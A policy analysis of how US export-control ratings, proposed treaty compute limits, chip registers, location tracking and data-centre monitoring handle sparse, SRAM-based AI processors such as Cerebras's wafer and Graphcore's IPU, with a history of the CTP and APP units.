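One condition, according to the summary in the Federal Register, is that the chip was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out on January 15, 2026. Nvidia didn't announce the Groq 3 LPU until March. The operative text omits this condition, so it is unclear whether the bureau could reject an application because of it. Nvidia could more easily show that the chip is available now, since StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that early commercial adoption is under way.

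Export volume is capped at half the TPP shipped to American customers. If American customers had received ten racks, or 2,560 LPUs, the cap would be 1,280 LPUs. The seller must also show that the exports would not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or divert manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American users. That may be easier to show for the LPU than for a GPU, because the LPU uses no HBM and is made by Samsung, while TSMC makes Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

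The chips would also have to ship from the United States after being tested there, because shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The laboratory would confirm the TPP and the DRAM bandwidth but would not measure the SRAM's speed.

Other conditions concern the customer, so a chip's specifications alone cannot satisfy them. The exporter must list certain remote users and describe the buyer's security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

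The cap would allow few or no exports of the older SRAM chips. Tesla built the D1 for its own data centres and never sold it to American customers, so its cap, half of qualifying shipments, would be zero. Graphcore's sales were so small that any allowance for the GC200 or Bow would also be small. Of the chips in the table without their own DRAM, the LPU therefore comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it is not a training chip. Nvidia assigns training to its GPUs, and ServeTheHome describes the LPU as having no branching, which makes it poorly suited to workloads whose zeros change position during a run.

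### CPUs that cross the line

Ordinary server CPUs are also MIMD machines, although their cores share memory. Some now exceed limits that regulators wrote for AI accelerators. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs. It found that Tesla's D1, which it classes as a CPU, and three versions of the Prodigy processor from the start-up Tachyum may need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for the lighter treatment in paragraph b.

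CSET doubts that the bureau meant 3A090 to cover general-purpose processors. The bureau left them out when it listed the types of chips it had in mind for 3A090, but included them in a separate anti-terrorism control on less powerful chips. Even so, the text of 3A090 applies to any processor that meets its numerical thresholds.

CPUs reach those numbers mainly because designers have added matrix units to their cores. These units let a cloud company run AI models without a separate accelerator. To CSET's knowledge, customers use such CPUs mostly to run models rather than train them.

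Rating a CPU takes some judgement because makers rarely publish its performance in trillions of operations per second. CSET multiplies the operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Makers advertise at least two clock speeds, a guaranteed base speed and a faster boost speed, and the bureau has not specified which one applies. CSET uses the all-core boost speed where the maker publishes one, which fits the rule's instruction to take the theoretical maximum.

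The choice can decide whether a chip is controlled. Take a CPU with 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of silicon:

| Clock speed | Operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GHz (base) | 249 trillion | 1,990 | 1.3 | outside |
| 2.9 GHz (boost) | 380 trillion | 3,040 | 2.0 | b.1 |

Even the lower rating is calculated as if every operation were independent, the data were always available and the chip stayed cool. CSET accepts that real speeds will usually be lower, but the formula applies the same generous assumptions to GPUs.

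CSET expects American designers to respond by disabling the matrix extensions in versions for China. Intel has already removed a vector extension from one family of desktop CPUs, first in software and later physically. On recent Xeons, the matrix extension performs about eight times as many 8-bit operations per cycle as the vector units, so disabling it would cut the TPP in this example from 3,040 to about 380.

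That remedy would work well for dense networks but poorly for sparse ones. Matrix units are little help when a network's zeros are scattered, so a many-core chip could lose most of its rating while keeping most of its speed on networks with unstructured sparsity. Most of the TPP of the IPU and the D1 also comes from matrix units.

CSET's other concern also applies to SRAM-based chips. Foundries had to treat designs that combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors as a sign that a customer might be evading the controls. CSET notes that very few CPUs contain HBM. The GC200 has none either, so it would not trigger this warning even though it has about 59 billion transistors. The January 2025 due-diligence rule closed much of this gap by presuming that a logic chip made with an advanced process is controlled, whether or not it has HBM.

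### What remains outside

Only NorthPole, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 fall below the cut-offs, and none could realistically train a large model. IBM designed NorthPole to run finished models, and its matrix units work on integers of 8 bits or fewer. Training normally needs floating-point numbers to accumulate many small corrections to the weights. Loihi 2 can learn on the chip, but the 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in Hala Point have a combined TPP of at most 160,000, less than that of a single Cerebras wafer. At 40% utilisation, Hala Point would need roughly 40 years or more to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

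A slower version of a controlled chip would be a more serious possibility. If Graphcore sold the GC200 at 59% of its normal speed, its TPP would be 2,360 and its density 2.9, which falls outside every row. Each chip would keep its 900 MB of SRAM and its ability to handle scattered zeros. At 40% utilisation, about 22,000 of them could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days, as could about 3,250 H100s. The slowed GC200s would have almost 20 TB of SRAM in total, three times what the weights, gradients and optimiser state take up when training a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. With the 2.63-fold benefit from the scaling law, about 8,300 chips would be enough. The limit on remote access would not apply to them, because it counts only chips that are already controlled.

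This calculation leaves out the overhead of connecting so many small chips, and nobody has trained a large language model on nearly that many IPUs. But the gap in the rules is real, and Nvidia designed the H20, a version of the H100 for China, to fit it, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. If the government measured memory bandwidth as the January 2026 rule does, an SRAM chip could avoid the memory test, but it might still need a licence if it had fast links to other chips.

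The slowed GC200 would be no better than an H20 for dense training, since their ratings are almost the same, so any advantage would have to come from sparsity. It would also be harder to get manufactured, because its 59 billion transistors would subject it to the foundry presumption, which the November 2026 rule made harder for Chinese designers to overcome. An established designer in an allied country could get the chip made more easily, but would also need customers willing to build a cluster of thousands of chips around sparse training.

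## Whether chip-tracking schemes identify and count these machines

An export rating determines which chips a government wants to track, but someone must then find, identify and count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI that depend on this work. It divides the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

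The analysis leaves out CPUs and consumer GPUs but is meant to apply to AI accelerators of any type. It gives nearly all sizes in H100s, so sparse MIMD machines are a good test of whether it does.

### Registers and H100-equivalents

A register records which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), also calls for a global compute registry. Identifying a machine in a register is easy because the owner declares its model. The registrar then has to convert that model into a common unit.

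The H100-equivalent works well for GPUs. Nvidia's B200 equals about 2.3 H100s at both 16 and 8 bits. A Cerebras WSE-3 equals 15.8 H100s at 16 bits but only 7.9 at 8 bits, because the H100 runs twice as fast at the lower precision and the WSE-3 doesn't. At its advertised sparse speed, the WSE-3 counts as 126 H100s. A register of mixed hardware therefore needs to fix the precision and specify dense speed for its totals to be meaningful. TPP does both, and counts the WSE-3 as 15.8 H100s.

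Epoch AI's tally of chips and their owners is the nearest thing to a public register. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Another 1.12 million are attributable to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Much of this last group is probably traceable too, so they estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for and that a hidden cluster could be no larger than that. They call these "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably lower.

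This upper limit leaves out machines that Epoch AI's sales data don't cover, including those of Cerebras and Graphcore. The omission makes little difference for now, because Cerebras had shipped so few wafers before its OpenAI contract. The contract could add 30,000 wafers, equivalent to between 237,000 and 474,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision. That is too many to leave out of a register, even though OpenAI would be known to be their main user.

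Al Ramiah and colleagues considered adding memory and interconnect speeds to the unit, but decided that FLOP and FLOP/s make a clearer trigger and kept the other measures for secondary checks. One is arithmetic intensity, defined as operations per second divided by memory operations per second. Counting bytes read, an H100 has a ratio of about 295. The wafer's ratio depends on which memory is counted, whereas an inspector used to GPUs would expect a single number. With the wafer's own SRAM the ratio is about 0.7, so memory would seem never to hold the machine back. With the 150 GB/s link to external memory it is about 104,000, so the machine would seem barely able to work. The first figure is informative for a model that fits on the wafer, and the second for one that has to stream in.

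### Treaty limits in H100s and in wafers

Three of the eight proposals limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. The lowest limit is in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters of $10^{17}$ FLOP/s or more and ban those above $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list these figures without stating the numerical precision, so the conversions below assume 16 bits.

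| Proposal | Limit | Effect | H100s | WSE-3 wafers, dense speed | WSE-3 wafers, advertised speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | monitoring | 16 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | licence | 101 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Aguirre | $10^{18}$ FLOP/s | licence | 1,010 | 64 | 8 |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | ban | 10,100 | 640 | 80 |
| Aguirre | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | ban | 101,000 | 6,400 | 800 |

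The first row comes from

$$\frac{16 \times 989}{15{,}625} \approx 1.01 \text{ wafers},$$

with both speeds in trillions of operations per second. One wafer is therefore almost exactly at the limit. If the treaty instead counted devices, with 16 accelerators of any kind as the limit, an owner of 15 wafers would be below it with the dense speed of 237 H100s. That is more than twice the hardware for which Miotti and colleagues would require a licence. The same count would put 16 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips under monitoring, although together they have at most a seventh of one H100's 8-bit speed. A limit in rated performance sorts both cases correctly.

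A limit on rated performance also has to specify whether operations on zeros count when the chip skips them. At the advertised speed, which counts them, one wafer exceeds the $10^{17}$ limit. At the dense speed, it takes seven wafers to exceed it. The dense figure is the better choice because the real advantage of a sparse run is probably much smaller than the advertised eightfold, and export rules already use it. Each proposal also limits the number of operations in a training run, with the threshold for an outright ban ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. These limits have the same problem with sparse runs as the European and Californian thresholds.

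### What factories and packagers see

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible because a few companies control each step of production. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns.

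Only some of these steps apply to sparse MIMD processors. TSMC makes the WSE-3, the GC200 and Tesla's D1, so its factory records would cover all three. None of them uses HBM or the packaging that goes with it. Making the WSE-3 requires EUV machines, but the 7-nanometre process used for the GC200 and the D1 doesn't.

Each H100 carries five stacks of HBM, so a monitor can check the number of GPUs a company declares against memory makers' sales. SRAM-based chips don't allow this check because they have no separate memory supplier. However, Cerebras is one company with one main product, and its uncut wafers are hard to mistake for anything else.

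Factories also count their output in silicon wafers. One wafer of H100s holds about 60 whole chips before defects, with a combined TPP of about 950,000, while one Cerebras wafer has a TPP of 250,000. Relative to H100s, a register that counts wafers would therefore overstate the Cerebras machine's TPP almost fourfold, whereas one that counts devices would understate it.

US rules already require chip factories to screen designs. The older warning sign that CSET examined requires both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, so it misses every SRAM-based chip. The presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2025 doesn't depend on HBM, and one way to overcome it is for the chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packaged chips without HBM, the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a higher limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion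 from 2029.

That allowance looks like a gap made for SRAM-based chips, but the makers' transistor counts suggest otherwise.

| Chip | Transistors | HBM | Older warning sign | Under 30 billion | Under 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4 trillion | no | no | no | no |
| Graphcore GC200 | 59 billion | no | no | no | no |
| Tesla D1 | 50 billion | no | no | no | no |
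| IBM NorthPole | 22 billion | no | no | yes | yes |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 2.3 billion | no | no | yes | yes |

The chips that export controls cover are all above both limits, and the two that the controls leave out are below both. This is partly because SRAM itself consumes transistors, normally six for each bit. The GC200's 900 MB needs

$$900 \times 10^{6} \times 8 \times 6 \approx 43 \text{ billion}$$

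of them, more than the whole allowance for 2029 before the chip has done any arithmetic. A GPU keeps most of its memory in separate HBM stacks, so its processor can be powerful with fewer transistors per byte. Counting transistors is therefore a better sign for SRAM-based designs than it may seem, and much better than looking for HBM.

The November 2026 rule narrowed these exemptions only for chips whose designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", as Morrison Foerster explains. Whether the change applies depends on who designed the chip and where that company is based, so it should affect a GPU and a sparse processor from the same company in the same way. Designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status, under a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). After that date, designers that have applied may count as authorized for 180 days.

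CSET also suggests controls on processor intellectual property. Nearly all CPUs depend on designs or instruction sets from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of the open RISC-V standard. Licence records could therefore reveal a many-core chip built from licensed cores, such as SpiNNaker2 with its Arm processors, but they would not reveal the IPU or the wafer, whose makers designed their own instruction sets.

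### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Once a chip has left the country, the US government has few ways to check where it is. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require tracking for advanced AI chips abroad. As introduced, it applied to products in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 and a few related entries, so whether a chip is tracked would depend on its dense rating. That version would cover the WSE-3, the GC200 and the Groq 3 LPU but not NorthPole or Loihi 2.

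The bill would let the department choose among techniques and give it a year from enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site are one example. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chip.

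Inspections and company statements work for any machine that an inspector can identify by its label. A location signal requires the chip's maker to provide a secure way for the chip to reply to messages. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip's reply proves which device it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 100 kilometres away. The method doesn't depend on how the chip multiplies, so with the maker's support it could work for a wafer or an IPU as well as for a GPU.

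In practice, the check locates chips to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough for the bill's purpose. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants to know which country each exported chip goes to. But 20 miles is too coarse to show whether two groups of chips are in the same building. The check also counts devices, so it doesn't distinguish a wafer from an H100 until someone adds their ratings.

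In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, but never put this in writing.

Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the tool as free and the requirement as part of a wider push on export compliance. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and judges their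 location from server data and signal delays. 100,000 is probably only 1% or 2% of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia has sold since 2022. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

This is one company's tool for its own products, so a national count based on it would include no wafers or IPUs. But so few of these machines exist that audits, which the bill also allows, may be cheaper than developing a location signal.

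The bill is close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By December 9, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

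The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the final text measures capability by TPP, the WSE-3 would be far above the threshold, with almost seven times the B200's TPP. The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. These restrictions would apply before a factory decides what kind of processor to make, so it wouldn't matter whether the processor is sparse.

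### Meters and records inside the data centre

A chip's location doesn't show how much training it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and several could provide that information. Its description of the monitoring mechanisms uses GPUs as examples and doesn't mention neuromorphic chips.

The simplest mechanism uses the billing records that cloud providers already keep, which show what hardware each customer used and for how long. One proposal would have providers add up chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation and dense speed, $10^{25}$ operations take about 7 million H100-hours but only 444,000 wafer-hours, so a provider that set its warning in GPU-hours would notice a run on wafers very late. Multiplying the hours by each chip's TPP fixes this for dense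 runs.

Software can also try to recognise AI training from its effects on a cluster. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from a GPU cluster at MIT. They relied on signs such as power draw, network traffic, memory bandwidth and how busy the accelerator's cores are. A processor that works from SRAM may send little traffic to external memory, or send it with different timing, so the classifier would need new training data. Another sign in the taxonomy is the share of multiply-accumulate steps among all instructions, which is high in dense training. This sign is weaker for sparse programs, which spend more of their instructions finding the nonzero values, and for spiking networks, whose forward pass adds without multiplying.

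A meter on the chip would measure computation more directly. The H100 already has counters for its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, which engineers built for debugging. One design for a tamper-resistant version spreads small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks would add less than 1% to an H100's transistor count. The overhead would also be small on many-core chips. One block for each of the wafer's 900,000 cores would take up to 36 billion transistors, or 0.9% of the total.

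A second design puts a single guard processor inside a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and all data entering or leaving the chip. Monitoring the data would be easier on the wafer than on a GPU because the external link is so narrow, but monitoring the instructions would be much harder because every core runs its own. Neither design has a working prototype. The taxonomy cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years.

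Even a perfect meter would record only executed operations. Excluding attention, it would count ten times as many operations for the sparse 500-billion-parameter model on GPUs as on machines that skip every zero. The meter would settle disputes about utilisation, but a regulator who wanted the dense-equivalent figure would still have to ask the developer about the model.

### Power, cooling and buildings

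An undeclared cluster has to be found by its physical signs. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and ordinary buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. At 1 megawatt the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 kilowatts the cluster fits in a 12-metre container. The limit rests mainly on one analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

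These signs carry over well to these machines because any chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, whether or not it multiplies by zeros. The conversion from megawatts to computing power does change. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, a 10-megawatt site could run 400 wafers. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, they equal about 6,300 H100s, so an inspector who assumed the site held GPUs would overestimate its computing power. With the 2.63-fold benefit that sparsity brings under favourable conditions, the wafers would do the work of about 16,600 H100s, and the inspector would underestimate it. The error is less than a factor of two in both cases. At 40% utilisation on dense work, the 400 wafers would need about 46 days to reach Europe's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations.

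Neuromorphic machines are harder to detect by their power use. Intel says Hala Point draws at most 2.6 kilowatts, and its 8-bit speed is at most that of about ten H100s. That is around a quarter of the power that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for that speed. This would be a serious weakness in detection by power use if such machines could train large models.

Electricity records have a similar reach but are less specific. A utility can easily spot a 10-megawatt load that barely changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Neither satellite images nor meter readings can distinguish a GPU from a wafer, so a count in H100-equivalents requires an inspection inside the building or a document that names the hardware.

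At the lowest treaty limit, physical signs such as power use don't help find clusters of any kind of chip. Sixteen H100s need about 16 kilowatts and one wafer needs 25, both less than ordinary commercial buildings use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for undeclared clusters to be the first method to fail as limits fall, well before factory records. For sparse MIMD machines, a treaty with that limit would depend almost entirely on records from TSMC and a handful of designers, in which one wafer is counted as about sixteen GPUs.

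## Whether a different unit would measure better

The US government has twice needed a new unit for its computer export controls, each time partly because designers had begun to build computers differently. Those two cases help show what changing the unit can achieve and how long it takes.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

In 1991 the Commerce Department adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter began with the calculating rate $R$ of each arithmetic unit and adjusted it for the word length $WL$, the number of bits in the numbers it handled:

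$$\text{TP} = R \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{WL}{96}\right)$$

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit one counted half. (TPP gives a 16-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one.)

The exporter then added up the units, but got only partial credit for each one after the first. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the 2001 US control list, sets the credit at 75% for units that share a memory. For units with separate memories, the credit falls in steps from 75% for the first 32 to 30% for any beyond the 256th, and slow links reduce it further.

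These discounts would have lowered the rating of a MIMD processor considerably. If each of the 1,472 tiles on Graphcore's IPU counts as one unit, the chip keeps

$$\frac{1 + 31 \times 0.75 + 32 \times 0.60 + 192 \times 0.45 + 1{,}216 \times 0.30}{1{,}472} \approx 34\%$$

of its summed performance, whereas a GPU whose cores share a memory keeps about 75%. Skipping zeros earned nothing even then, because the rules told exporters to ignore unusually fast multiplications by 0 or 1. The list also controlled systolic-array, neural and optical computers by type, whatever their speed.

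Before CTP took effect, the computer designer Gordon Bell objected in *If You Like Pointless Exercises* that no machine could reach its CTP, and that fast logical operations on 16-bit data could earn the same rating as 64-bit arithmetic. He preferred thresholds based on test programs such as Linpack, which solves large systems of linear equations. Bell was chief scientist at a computer maker, so he had an interest in looser rules, but he also pointed out that buyers could assemble the same computing power from parts below the limit.

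Buyers linked ordinary machines into clusters, which counted as many small computers because exporters didn't have to add together computers that communicated over a local area network. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined these clusters in *Export Controls* (2000). Clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

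The government mostly responded by raising the limit. In September 1993 it lifted restrictions on computers of up to 194 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). By early 2002 the limit for countries such as China was 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times as high.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), two analysts at the Congressional Research Service, trace the argument over CTP in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments described MTOPS as a poor benchmark. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank all wanted to abolish it. The government reviewed the controls in 2004, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The rule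 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) took effect in April 2006, about two years after the review and more than ten years after the 1995 study.

The new unit was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

$$\text{APP} = W_1 R_1 + W_2 R_2 + \dots + W_n R_n$$

Here $R$ is each processor's peak rate of 64-bit (or wider) floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. The weight $W$ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflected the share of its peak speed that each kind of machine achieved on scientific work. A vector computer with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second would therefore rate 1.8, and a non-vector computer with the same peak would rate 0.6. The limit was 0.75, so only the vector computer would have needed a licence.

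APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which fixed a problem with CTP. Cheap processors had gained fast short-word operations for multimedia, and the bureau estimated that these made CTP overstate their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. But AI developers later moved to short numbers, and APP assigns a rate of zero to any processor without 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, including the IPU and Cerebras's WSE-3.

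The bureau introduced a measure for AI chips in October 2022, more than 16 years after APP. Like TPP now, it multiplied operations per second by bit length. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) explains that the 2022 version used the larger of the input and output lengths, while the 2023 revision used only the input length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs with 32-bit results would rate 9,600 under the 2022 version, above the 4,800 threshold, and 2,400 under the 2023 revision, below it.

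The 2022 criteria also applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with that rate cut to 400 GB/s. The 2023 revision dropped the condition and added a performance density criterion. This change took only a year, probably in part because the United States acted without the other Wassenaar members.

Applied to the same two chips, the three formulas disagree widely.

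| Formula | Introduced | WSE-3's rating relative to one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| CTP | 1991 | about 6 times |
| APP | 2006 | zero |
| TPP | 2022, revised 2023 | 15.8 times |

The CTP figure comes from applying the old discounts to the two chips' 16-bit speeds and counting each core as one unit. On these chips, the choice of formula matters far more than the two- or threefold error that sparsity probably introduces into TPP.

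### Adjusting TPP for zeros

No current proposal is best by every criterion. The table shows who could verify each measure and when the result would be available.

| Measure | Who could verify it | Known before training starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-adjusted TPP | a testing laboratory | yes |
| Information processed per second | a laboratory for a chip's maximum; for a run, only someone with the data | the maximum only |
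| A scaling model for each architecture | specialists who know the cluster's design | as a forecast |
| Energy or latency per token | a laboratory with the finished model | no |
| Energy for the whole run | the electricity supplier | as a forecast |
| Time to train a benchmark model | a testing laboratory | yes |
| Capability evaluations | evaluators with access to the model | no |
| Training cost | auditors | as a budget |

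The smallest change would be to multiply a chip's TPP by the benefit it gets from sparsity. Using the makers' advertised speeds, the WSE-3 would rate 2,000,000 and the H100 31,700, a ratio of 63. This method counts every skipped operation as if it had improved the model. The scaling law by Frantar and colleagues gives more realistic multipliers of 2.63 for the WSE-3 at 87.5% zeros and 1.56 for the H100's 2:4 pattern. These lower the ratings to about 657,000 and 24,700, and the ratio to 27. Even these ratings overstate the benefit for both chips, since they assume that a developer can fix the zeros from the start without losing accuracy.

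Both chips need a licence with or without the adjustment. The adjustment could matter for a chip below the 4,800 threshold, such as the hypothetical slowed version of Graphcore's GC200, whose TPP would rise from 2,360 to about 6,200. But that figure assumes the chip handles scattered zeros at full speed. In tests by Li and colleagues, sparse products sometimes ran slower than dense ones on the IPU, so a laboratory would have to measure the benefit.

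The bureau would also have to choose the size of the test matrix and the share and arrangement of its zeros. A manufacturer could then design a chip that does poorly on that test but well on slightly different matrices. It could also sell a chip with its sparse features switched off and enable them later through software.

### Counting information

Hawkins and Vuduc, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose measuring computation in bits, as engineers measure communication. Their unit is mutual information, the amount that the inputs $X$ and the output $Y$ of an operation reveal about each other:

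$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the inputs, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the output. An operation that always gives the same result scores zero. A comparison with two possible answers scores at most one bit, no matter how long the numbers are.

A chip's maximum comes from the inputs that give the highest score. For ordinary arithmetic it is roughly the total number of input bits or output bits, whichever is smaller. If an H100 multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit total, each step handles at most 32 bits:

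$$494.5 \text{ trillion steps} \times 32 \approx 15{,}800 \text{ trillion bits per second}$$

That is the same number as its TPP. The WSE-3 would likewise score 250,000 if it also kept 32-bit totals. Hawkins and Vuduc note that their measure approximately reduces to the government's, so using it to rate chips would change almost nothing.

A unit based on information would make more difference when counting training. A zero whose position is known in advance carries no information, so multiplying by it adds nothing to the total. Training the 500-billion-parameter model with 90% of its weights at zero would therefore get the same count on wafers that skip the zeros as on GPUs that multiply by them. Counted in operations, the GPU total would be ten times the wafer total.

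Zeros that appear during the run count differently because their positions aren't known in advance. If 99% of activations are zero, learning whether a given activation is zero gives about 0.08 bits of information on average. The values of the nonzero activations add at most 0.16 bits, so each activation counts for at most about 0.24 bits on average instead of 16.

Counting bits is fairer between chips, but it doesn't fix the problem with capability. If sparse networks achieve more per executed operation than dense ones, they would also achieve more per bit. No experiment has yet shown that bits predict a model's loss better than operations do. An exact count also depends on the values passing through the chip, so a developer could claim that much of the data was predictable, and an outsider would need the data to check that claim.

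### A scaling model for each architecture

Another approach is to build a separate model for each kind of processor instead of using a common unit. Analysts would identify what limits each processor's design, manufacture and deployment, and revise their forecasts when engineers remove one of those limits. Kashif and colleagues similarly want regulators to classify architectures, for instance by whether their weights stay fixed or keep changing in use.

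The WSE-3 illustrates the benefit. By TPP, 1,000 wafers equal about 15,800 H100s. But when the weights stream in from external memory and a batch holds 16 million tokens, the link to that memory limits their dense training to $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, which about 9,100 H100s would match at 40% utilisation. A performance model of the wafer would include that limit, and would raise it if three quarters of the weights were zero. A performance model of the H100 would instead be based mainly on utilisation.

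When a category has legal consequences, designers have a reason to build just outside it. APP was a simple version of this idea, with two categories, one weighted three times as heavily as the other. The bureau defined a vector processor as one with at least two vector units and eight registers of at least 64 elements each. On a literal reading, a designer who shortened the registers to 63 elements could cut the machine's rating by two thirds. Modern AI processors differ in many more ways than vector and non-vector machines did, so sorting them into categories would give designers more boundaries to exploit.

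Separate models seem more useful for setting a threshold than as the threshold itself. The bureau could use them to find out that a TPP limit is too loose for wafers, and exporters would still calculate only TPP.

### Energy and latency

Kashif and colleagues suggest replacing operation counts with energy per output. In the benchmark they cite, NorthPole used about 0.024 joules per token and the H100 about 1.7. But sixteen NorthPole cards processed a batch of 28 sequences, while a single H100 processed one sequence. A larger batch would have let the GPU reuse each weight it fetched, so much of the 70-fold gap may come from the test conditions.

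It is also unclear whether high or low energy use should worry a regulator. Kashif and colleagues report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. That is impressively efficient, but recognising digits is a trivial capability. Latency has a similar flaw. In the NorthPole comparison, a token took about 1 millisecond on IBM's cards and 2.46 milliseconds on the H100, but only the H100 is suited to training large models.

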